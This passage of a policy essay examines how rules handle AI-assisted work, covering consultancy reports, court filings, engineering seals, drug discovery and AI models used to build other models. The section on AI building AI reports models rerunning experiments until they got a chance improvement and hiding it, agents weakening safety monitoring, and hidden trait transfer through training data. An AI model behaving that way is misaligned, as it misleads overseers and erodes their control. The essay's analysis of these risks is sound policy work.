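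Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that DEWR, after an internal assessment, had agreed to let the consultants analyze the code with ChatGPT-based tools running in DEWR's own cloud account. Shortly before delivering the report, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the footnotes. Deloitte does not mention asking for consent to this second use. It sounded like routine clerical work, less risky than the code analysis, but the known errors, including the false citations, apparently came from it.

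In its letter, Deloitte also said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive (2025) apologized to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte needs a better review process if staff followed the existing one, but improving the written process would not have helped if they skipped it.

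The firm maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, according to Accounting Times. That may be true, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis of DEWR's code, and finding an invented book in the references, which they can look up, gives them some reason to doubt the parts they can't check.

Optional contract clauses on AI had existed since March 2025 (Australian Government Solicitor, *Legal update no. 327*), but Deloitte had signed three months earlier. The law firm Mallesons, in *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, reads them as covering a consultant's research and a software supplier's coding, both of which are build-time uses. In December 2025 the government went further and changed the forms for its main panel of approved consultants, a panel most national departments have to use. In the Department of Finance's template for requesting a quote, *Schedule 5* (2025), an agency either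 permits or forbids AI. If it permits AI, the consultant must name the systems and describe what each will do, how much of the work it will do, what government data it will receive and how people will oversee it. A notice from the department adds that consultants may then use only the AI the agency has approved, and must check the quality of its output and keep detailed records.

These rules focus on the tool and on disclosure. They might not have stopped the false footnotes, because the consultants could have described that work as "drafting support", one of the purposes the template suggests, and few officials would have objected. The duty to check output addresses the problem more directly. Oberon Review reports that the government also planned to add a clause to its library of standard clauses under which consultants remain fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI.

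Forbidding AI is difficult because the template's ban, read literally, could rule out a modern grammar checker or search engine. A consultant under the ban may not use "any AI Systems in the delivery of the Services", and the template, much like the EU, defines an AI system mainly by its ability to make inferences. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

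The strongest penalty may be removal from the government's list of approved suppliers, rather than anything in an AI clause. The Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on that list in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Removal would probably cost the firm far more than A$97,000.

### Court filings

Judges see invented citations much more often than government departments seem to. Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, mostly citations to cases that do not exist. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, which sells legal software, reports that it held 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492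 from the United States.

The database counts decisions, so it leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed or that a judge let pass without comment. It also includes some cases where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. The number of decisions listed has tripled in under ten months, which could reflect greater use of AI, more suspicious judges or older decisions that Charlotin found late. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Together these are about 40% of the US total, so most of the others presumably involve people who represented themselves and had no professional license at risk.

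Courts disagree about what to require. The table includes two American rules described in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales.

| Court | Must filers disclose AI use? | What must they confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts | No, and local courts may not require it | They have read the document, and its legal authorities exist and are accurately cited |
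| Northern District of Texas | Yes, on the first page of a brief | The usual duties of anyone who signs |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Yes, including the tool and the passages it wrote | They have verified every citation |
| Federal Court of Australia | For some evidence, or when the court asks | Authorities exist and support the argument |
| England and Wales (proposed) | For trial witness statements and expert reports | A named lawyer takes responsibility for legal arguments |

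Florida changed its rule in May 2026 because several of its local courts had adopted different disclosure requirements. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced them with a single duty on whoever signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a party without one. A signer vouches for the grounds of the filing "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new clause on legal authorities has no such qualification. Someone who honestly trusted a chatbot therefore still breaks the rule if a cited case does not exist, and the court may impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the proceedings. The rule does not mention AI and would apply equally if a clerk had invented the case.

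This works well for invented cases, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. It is less clear that "accurately cited" covers a real case that does not support the lawyer's point. In its broader *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia expects the person responsible for a document to have confirmed that each authority supports the proposition it is cited for and that chronologies are accurate.

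The Civil Justice Council's position on legal argument is similar to Florida's. It proposes no new rule if the document names the lawyer who takes responsibility for it. One reason is that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers will find it hard to say when they have used it. Another is that naming the tool might suggest that the tool shares the blame.

For evidence, the Council proposes the opposite. It would require the lawyer to declare that AI has not generated, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence in a trial witness statement. New South Wales already requires a similar declaration. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, and its value depends on that. If a witness says, "I think the car was red, but it was getting dark," and a model changes this to "The car was red," a reader can't tell that the witness was unsure. Because the court is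 partly judging how the statement was produced, a rule about only the finished text isn't enough.

Experts would have more freedom under the proposal, because they may have good reasons to analyze data with AI, but they would have to name the tools and explain how they used them. In a survey of 525 expert witnesses that the Civil Justice Council cites, 20% had used AI in that work. These are still proposals. In mid-November, the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed only the interim report.

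### Engineering drawings

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the drawings for most large structures. State law sets the conditions, and many states follow the Model Law and Model Rules of NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. An engineer may seal only work that is within their competence and prepared under their *responsible charge*, which the Model Law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work.

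The National Society of Professional Engineers says in its position statement on responsible charge that an engineer who only reviews finished drawings has not been in responsible charge of them. The engineer must have made or directed the decisions during the design. This is stricter than Florida's condition for court filings. A lawyer may sign a brief that someone else wrote, after reading it and checking the citations.

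NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer's use of AI in Case 24-02. The engineer used a chatbot to draft a report on groundwater contamination and checked the text thoroughly. The engineer also used AI drafting software for the design documents, but reviewed them only at a high level. The client found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board faulted the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into the chatbot and for failing to keep responsible charge of the design. It did not object to either tool in itself, and it found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

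The American Society of Civil Engineers takes a compatible view in Policy Statement 573, stating that AI can't be held accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgment. Neither society proposes to license or test the software. Engineers have relied on structural analysis programs for decades under the same arrangement, in which the engineer who seals the work is responsible for it.

A strict reading of responsible charge could make it impossible to seal anything a model designed, since no human directed each choice. The Model Rules have a provision for engineers who take over another's unfinished project, and it could apply here. The successor may adopt the work only by redoing the professional services, including the calculations and building code research, but need not redraw the sheets. For an AI-generated bridge, the engineer would independently calculate the loads and check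 the members, then keep the drawing if it matched the results. This standard is demanding and would remove some of the labor saved by using AI. The engineer would still save a good deal, because they would check only the final design and not the many others the software may have considered.

### Medicines

Medicines regulators care least about how a product was first conceived. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI.

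Nobody has to approve the model that designed rentosertib. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, but it explicitly excludes drug discovery. The European Medicines Agency gave a reason in its 2024 reflection paper on AI: if a model performs badly at discovery, the company mainly bears the loss, having spent money on a poor candidate.

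Patients have other protection. A company must first test a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in small groups of people, and then in larger trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues describe an earlier trial of rentosertib with 71 patients over 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the result is only encouraging. The Phase 3 trial has to establish whether the benefit is real, and it would have to do so in the same way if a chemist had designed the molecule without AI.

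Trials can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if 600 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. Regulators accept this risk for all drugs and require companies to watch for problems after approval. Drugs designed with AI would need different rules only if their harms tended to be rarer or slower to appear than those of other drugs, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

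The FDA focuses on AI whose output is part of the evidence. Its draft guidance gives the example of a model that predicts which trial participants are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction and can go home without hospital monitoring. The company would have to define the question and the model's role, then rate the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. It would then plan, run and document tests suited to that risk, and judge whether the model is good enough for its role. The Civil Justice Council made nearly the same distinction by treating evidence differently from argument. Lawyers may get an argument from any source because the judge will test it, but the judge relies on the evidence to do so.

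### When a signature is real control

A 500-page report cannot be tested in a Phase 3 trial as a drug can, so oversight has to rely more on a signature. The signature always establishes who is accountable for the document, and the prospect of sanctions gives that person a reason to be careful. It also shows that someone has controlled the content only if the signer is competent to recognize an error, has enough time to look for one, has access to the reasoning behind the conclusions, and has the power to refuse to sign.

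Suppose a model drafts a 500-page report on the environmental effects of a new dam, and an experienced engineer has to sign it within one eight-hour workday.

At 400 words a page, the report has 200,000 words, which would take about 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The engineer has less than a minute for each page, with no time to check anything, and could not meet even Florida's most basic requirement, that the signer has read the document.

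The engineer could check a sample instead. Suppose the report has 600 references, ten of which the model invented, and each takes five minutes to look up. Checking 60 would take five hours, leaving three for everything else. A random sample of that size has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and one is enough to justify sending the report back. Finding none would be much less useful, because by the rule of three that result is still compatible with nearly 30 invented references in the whole report.

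It is also doubtful that the engineer is competent to check the whole report, which probably covers geology, fish, traffic and flood statistics. A human team would have included a specialist in each subject who would notice an absurd figure, but a model can write all the chapters without any of them. The engineer may be an excellent judge of the section on the dam's foundations and no better than any other reader at checking the one on fish.

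If a human team wrote the draft, the engineer could telephone whoever wrote a chapter and ask why it assumes a certain rainfall. A model will answer the same question fluently, but the Federal Court of Australia warns that these tools may confirm that information is accurate "even when it is not". The engineer therefore needs the draft to come with material to check independently, such as the rainfall data and the calculations. Without these, even a month might not be enough to check the draft.

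An engineer may have the formal power to refuse to sign a report but be unable to use it in practice. If the application is due the next morning, refusing could delay the dam by a season, and the engineer's employer will know who made that decision. An engineer who has never sent a report back, and doesn't know anyone who has, is unlikely to refuse.

The signature in this example therefore identifies someone to blame but provides almost no control. The result would be different if the engineer had directed the work for months, agreed the assumptions in advance, and gone through each chapter with the relevant specialist. One day might then be enough to confirm that the final version matches what they had approved. This is why the engineers' rule is based on involvement throughout the design. A rule that requires only human review of the document can easily be met with a superficial review.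 The EU's exemption from labeling AI-written text that a person has reviewed has this weakness, as does any requirement for human approval of code that reviewers have no time to read.

A client could ask for a short record with the signature, showing who checked which chapters, what sources they checked them against, and what they changed. The specialists could also sign for their own chapters, so that nobody has to vouch for the material on fish without knowing the subject. If the engineer has only one day for checking, the honest course is to sign only for the parts they have checked.

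## AI used to build other AI

An engineer who approves a bridge design made with AI can recalculate the loads and compare them with the drawing. Nobody can check a new language model as completely, because what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read code or a drawing. Yet AI companies use their existing models to do much of the work of making new ones.

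Suppose a company uses a model, M, internally and never sells it. M writes training code for a new model, N. It also generates some of N's training examples, grades N's practice answers and writes some of the safety tests N must pass. The company then sells N, which runs in thousands of products. M is build-time AI for N, as the coding agent was for calculator B. It was unclear whether AI rules covered B, the finished program. They clearly cover N, but they may not cover M.

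If M also watches the company's coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious behavior, it is run-time AI in the monitoring software too.

M may also pass on more to N than a reviewer can see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The lists never mentioned animals, so someone who read them all would have found nothing wrong. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

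### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The filing also reports that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Both figures cover the whole codebase, so they presumably include plenty of code unrelated to training models.

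These figures also measure how much code engineers produce rather than how much progress they make. When the increase per engineer was only eightfold, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said it almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks even that was somewhat high.

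Another estimate bears more directly on who builds the models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share at under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings of Claude's contribution by Anthropic's own models.

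METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

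METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without using AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

AI working alone did much less well in a test by the research group Epoch AI. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no improvement.

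The METR and Epoch AI results are compatible. METR measured how fast a company improves when people choose the goals and AI does much of the work. It also found that AI working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Epoch AI tested whole research projects, though it compared the models with only one human discovery.

For governance, the models' reports in Epoch AI's test may matter more than their scores. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better result by chance, and neither write-up properly disclosed this. If M did the same with N's safety tests, the company's safety documents could be wrong without anyone intending it. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

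People have limited time to catch such problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic therefore also has Claude review each proposed code change. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures, which is useful but far from enough to replace other checks.

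### Whether the law covers a model that a company never releases

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other products. Lawmakers added these rules late in the negotiations, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A company that offers such a model must document how it trained and tested it, among other duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*. The company must then also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

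These duties normally begin when a company puts a model on the market, which M's owner never does. The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. M would not qualify if its owner also used it to draft marketing emails, and it is debatable whether building a commercial product is scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, so the work on N is exempt until N goes on sale.

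M might still be covered if its use falls outside the exemption in Recital 97. A company's own model is exempt from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat other internal use as equivalent to putting the model on the market.

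If model M screens model N's answers for dangerous content while customers use N, M is probably essential to providing N. If M only wrote the training code, its work ended before N was first sold, and the company could argue that human programmers could have done the same work more slowly. A regulator could reply that a model that leads a quarter of the company's research is essential in any ordinary sense. The company's argument seems slightly stronger, because the recital refers to providing a product, not developing one.

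If a company uses one AI model, M, to build another, N, then M could appear in N's documentation. Under the European Commission's template for the public summary of a model's training data, companies give information about any AI that generated synthetic training examples, including their own unreleased models. M would belong in the summary if it wrote N's training examples, but not if it wrote the code that trained N. The company must also describe N's training process and main design choices in the technical documentation, which may or may not involve naming M.

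Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and treats a model's ability to automate AI research as relevant to that risk. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, describing how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A regulator would want exactly this information about M, but the report is due when a model goes on the market, so M's owner would have to write one about N but not M.

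California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more clearly to M. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from a model that gets around oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

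SB 53 uses "catastrophic" only for certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer whose agent disables a monitor and lies about it has to report this only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of such an incident. The law also does not require the developer to record which models M helped to build or how much of that work M led.

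New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, and its provisions on internal use appear similar. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Rule | Does it cover a model that is never released? | Does it ask about the model's role in building others? |
|---|---|---|
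| AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Usually not, unless internal use is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Partly, if the model generated training data for a released one |
| EU code of practice | Usually not | Yes, for the models it covers |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, above its thresholds | Not specifically |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, above its thresholds, from January 2027 | Apparently not specifically |

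### Attaching duties to the capable model

One way to close these gaps is to regulate the most capable models wherever companies use them, without changing which finished products count as AI. The argument has four steps:

1. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities and on what it can access, and it can do some kinds of harm without ever being on sale.
2. The same model can write a payroll program in the morning and another model's safety tests in the afternoon.
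3. Regulators would struggle to trace AI's part in millions of finished programs, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and those companies can keep track of how their own staff use them.
4. The duties should therefore begin when a company starts to rely on such a model, whether its customers or only its staff use it.

Under a rule like this, M's owner would have to assess M before letting it change training code. The owner would also have to record what M contributed to N and have a person approve any change M makes to safety monitoring. Nobody would have to decide whether calculator B is an AI system. The rule would do little for B's applicants, though, because a model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still copy an income limit incorrectly.

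Gardhouse and colleagues warn that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise from how people deploy agents. The same model, M, is much more dangerous when it can edit the monitoring software than when it can only suggest changes. The duties should therefore depend on M's access as well as its abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that responsibility for agents is often divided among several companies. That problem is smaller for internal use, where one company trains the model, builds the agent and uses it.

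Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish three measurements that would suit such a rule: how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. It has published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its internal risk teams have. Other large developers would therefore find it hard to argue that such reporting is impossible.

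### Trade secrets, outside checks and smaller models

A detailed account of how M helped to build N might teach competitors to do the same. Anthropic gave this reason for removing material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed material included most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

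This is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but not from a regulator. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they keep the full version for five years. Some of what companies withhold, such as how much AI has sped up their research, would also be of little use to competitors because it would not help them train a model. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a version it kept private, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from that version that one of the main indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

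The objection that outsiders can't check what companies report is harder to answer. METR was at Anthropic by invitation, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. The assessment also took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. A regulator would need to repeat this at each large developer, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the necessary expertise.

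Even so, METR has used its limited access to reach findings that Anthropic's own reports did not. METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A legal right of access would make such evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Until one exists, regulators should give companies' reports limited weight, but that is not a reason to stop requiring them.

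Thresholds based on computing power will miss some models. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is 6 × the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) × the number of word pieces in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion word pieces, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold. Such a model could still write faulty training code or grade another model's answers badly.

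Lowering the threshold would bring in many companies whose models pose little danger. It would probably be better to cover any model, regardless of size, that a large developer uses to build or monitor its most capable models. SB 53 does not do this, because its duties on internal use apply only to models above the threshold. The broader rule would still exclude small companies that use small models to build other small models. That seems acceptable while the most serious risks come from the largest models, but it would be less acceptable if small models trained on the answers of large ones nearly matched them.

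## Arguments for and against widening the rules

Rules on the models that AI companies use internally would affect only a few developers. Most organizations that build things with AI, including the agency with calculator B, never train a model. The case for giving them duties too has four premises:

1. Rules on AI exist to prevent harm.
2. Choices made while building a product affect how much harm it does.
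3. Checks on the finished product miss some of that harm.
4. Existing laws do not make developers keep the evidence needed to trace what the checks missed.

If all four are true, rules should cover at least some build-time AI. The argument leaves open whether the rules should do so by calling B an AI system.

A skeptic can agree that AI rules exist to prevent harm but argue that they target particular kinds of harm, such as harm from decisions that nobody can predict or explain. B is fixed code, so a programmer can find out why it refused a household, and benefits law already lets the household appeal. This is a good reason to leave B out of the EU's high-risk regime, but a weaker reason to have no rule about how the agency made B, because a wrongly refused household loses the same money whether the refusal comes from fixed code or from an AI.

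The premise about building choices also applies to human programmers. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still leads its development, made a similar point in October 2026. He thinks developers should understand their code whatever tools they use, and he sarcastically suggested banning compilers as well, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

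One reply is that people who write code by hand have to understand it, at least while they write it. In Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Xiaolong (James) Wang, a graduate student at Georgetown University, imagines a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. An AI wrote the braking code and no engineer ever read it, so when a court asks who is responsible, "the answer is silence". This is too pessimistic about the law, because the EU's Product Liability Directive makes the carmaker liable for a defective product even if nobody there can explain the defect. Engineers can also still read the code after the crash.

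Wang also discusses Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful conviction of more than 900 people who ran local branches. He argues the scandal would have been far worse if an AI had written Horizon. But the Post Office knew of at least two defects and kept prosecuting. The example arguably supports Torvalds's side more, because it shows how much harm an institution can do with conventional software when it refuses to accept the software is wrong.

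The objection to the third premise is that hidden faults are nothing new, and studies have not shown that AI-written code is less secure in general. But the premise requires only that checks miss some faults and that knowing a program's history would help people find them. That history is little help with a wrong income limit, which a clerk can find by reading the manual. It is more useful when someone finds an unexpected flaw in one program and needs to know which others to examine.

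On the fourth premise, the law firm Baker McKenzie argues that existing law already requires the most important safeguard, a review of agent-written code by a sufficiently experienced developer. It expects that companies will, in practice, be unable to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act without such a review. However, the Act does not state this, and it doesn't cover software that an agency develops only for itself. Even a thorough review may leave no record of which model wrote the code.

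Officials have taken both sides. The US Defense Department now requires records of the models that developers use, while the European Commission excluded source code from the AI Act's marking requirement.

### One flaw in a thousand products

The best answer to Torvalds is that one model can write code for thousands of companies, which no human programmer does.

Suppose 1,000 teams each build a different program, and each team has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake, such as never checking whether a login has expired. If the teams work independently, about 10 programs will have the flaw. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so more than 20 flawed programs would be very unusual.

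Now suppose all the teams use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it habitually leaves out the check. Either nearly all 1,000 programs will have the flaw or almost none will. The average is still about ten, but the standard deviation rises to about 100. The table adds a case in which five models, each with its own 1% chance of the habit, serve 200 teams each. For simplicity, it assumes that a model with the habit puts the flaw in every program it writes.

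| Who writes the code | Average number of flawed programs | Chance that at least 200 have the flaw | Chance that all 1,000 have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent teams | 10 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Five models, 200 teams each | 10 | 4.9% | One in 10 billion |
| One model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

An inspector who looks at one program at a time would estimate the same 1% risk in every case. The difference matters to an attacker, who can use the same method on all the flawed programs, and to a government whose offices can't help each other because they all have the same problem.

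A shared flaw is also easier to discover. Suppose each affected team has a 1% chance of noticing it in a given month. With ten affected teams, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000 teams, it is over 99.99%. But the discovery helps the other teams only if they learn that they may have the same flaw, and for that they need to know which model wrote their code.

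Real cases will usually be less extreme, because teams give different instructions, start from different code and catch some mistakes in review. Models do seem to repeat some patterns, though, such as the possible command injection that Improta and colleagues often found in Python code from OpenAI's model. No one knows how often such patterns produce the same exploitable flaw in many companies' products.

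Shared flaws also existed before AI, since thousands of programs may contain the same faulty library. Developers can search a software bill of materials (SBOM) for that library, but not for a flaw that an AI model tends to repeat in the code it writes.

### What crop regulation suggests

Governments have argued for forty years about whether to regulate genetically modified crops based on the plant itself (a product rule) or the method used to make it (a process rule).

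The United States regulated genetically modified plants mainly according to the plant itself rather than the technique used to make it. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the 1986 US policy assumed that biotechnology posed no special risks as a process, so federal agencies applied the laws that already covered similar conventional products. The EU's 2001 directive instead imposed special requirements on genetically modified organisms because of the technique used, and in 2018 the Court of Justice held that newer methods of altering a plant's genes were not exempt.

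The EU has now moved partway toward the American position. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. *Targeted mutagenesis* changes DNA at a chosen place, and *cisgenesis* inserts genetic material that breeders could already have introduced by crossing plants. The regulation divides the resulting plants into two categories:

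- **Category 1** plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They are exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms.
- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules. So do plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the change.

Regulators assign the category by examining the final plant, with limits on the size and number of changes. If a breeder inserts foreign DNA during development and removes it before release, that DNA doesn't affect the category. The European Commission says the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and apply from 17 July 2028.

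One reason for the change was that the old rules were hard to enforce. No laboratory test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a conventionally bred one if their DNA is identical. Calculators A and B raise the same problem if their code is identical. The treatment of temporary DNA also closely resembles the argument for ignoring a model that is absent when B runs.

But neither system is purely one type. A breeder who uses one of the new techniques must have an authority confirm that the plant belongs in category 1, while a conventional breeder of the same plant does not. EU law still regulates plants containing genes from species that can't be crossed with them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026), from a think tank that favors agricultural biotechnology, opposes this and calls for regulators to treat all crops alike. It also describes the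 US Department of Agriculture's biotechnology rules as process-based. In 2024 a court struck down the latest revision of those rules, and the department is now considering replacing them.

The parallel between gene-edited plants and AI-written software fails in several ways. The EU can test whether a plant could have come from conventional breeding, because some genetic changes couldn't have. But a person could have typed any program that a model writes, so the equivalent test would exempt all AI-written code. Regulators can also count the changes between an edited plant and its parent, whereas a new program may have no earlier version to compare it with. And a breeder chooses which gene to edit, but a coding agent makes many choices that nobody specified.

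Mistakes are also often easier to correct in software than in crops. Seeds and pollen can spread beyond anyone's control, while a company can often replace faulty software overnight if it knows which copies are affected. This is a reason to rely less on approving AI-written software before release and more on keeping records that help people find it afterward.

### Regulating planning, production or output

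Crop regulation shows that the choice between product and process rules depends partly on what inspectors can detect. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, generalize this. They divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and argue that the best stage to regulate depends on whether the regulator can measure the resulting harm or benefit at a reasonable cost, and on whether companies work in similar ways and keep the same methods for years.

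| | The regulator can measure results | The regulator can't measure results well |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies are similar and methods are stable** | Regulate output or methods | Regulate methods |
| **Companies differ or methods change** | Regulate output | Regulate planning |

Their example of planning rules is food safety. US meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which doesn't reliably detect bacteria. Since 1996, meat companies have had to identify the hazards at each stage, choose the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. The government does not approve the plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the plans and records and take samples.

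Software fits more than one cell of the table. A product rule suits B's income limits, which are easy to check. Security is much harder to measure, and developers' tools and methods change every few months, so a rule that specified a particular one would soon be out of date. Planning rules therefore suit security better.

An agency could write such a plan for B, and the plan would be the same whether or not B is an AI system. The hazard might be that the model misreads the policy manual. The control point would come before each release, when a benefits specialist compares every changed rule with the manual. The limit would be zero unexplained differences, and the agency would keep the signed comparison.

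Companies can also write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. A rule for software would have to require companies to follow their plans, and regulators would still need to test some finished programs. Officials may also disagree about what counts as good management, which is harder to judge than an income limit.

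### Overbreadth, neutrality and cost

The most common practical objection to widening the rules is that they would cover nearly all software. The objection succeeds against a rule that covers any program with a single AI-written line, because AI now writes so much code that nearly all programs will soon contain one. It is much weaker against a rule limited to software that could cause serious harm, such as programs that decide benefits or control brakes.

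A label that says only "AI-assisted" will also become less useful as AI use grows. When nearly every developer uses AI, it is more useful to know which model they used. By the entropy measure used for decision trees, a label found on 95% of programs provides about 0.29 bits of information, while the name of one of eight equally common models provides 3 bits.

Torvalds objects that rules shouldn't single out particular tools. Neutral rules are often better, and a requirement that someone understand every safety-critical change could apply to all code. But recording which tool was used is compatible with neutrality. A running Linux kernel can report which version of which compiler built it, and nobody considers that unfair.

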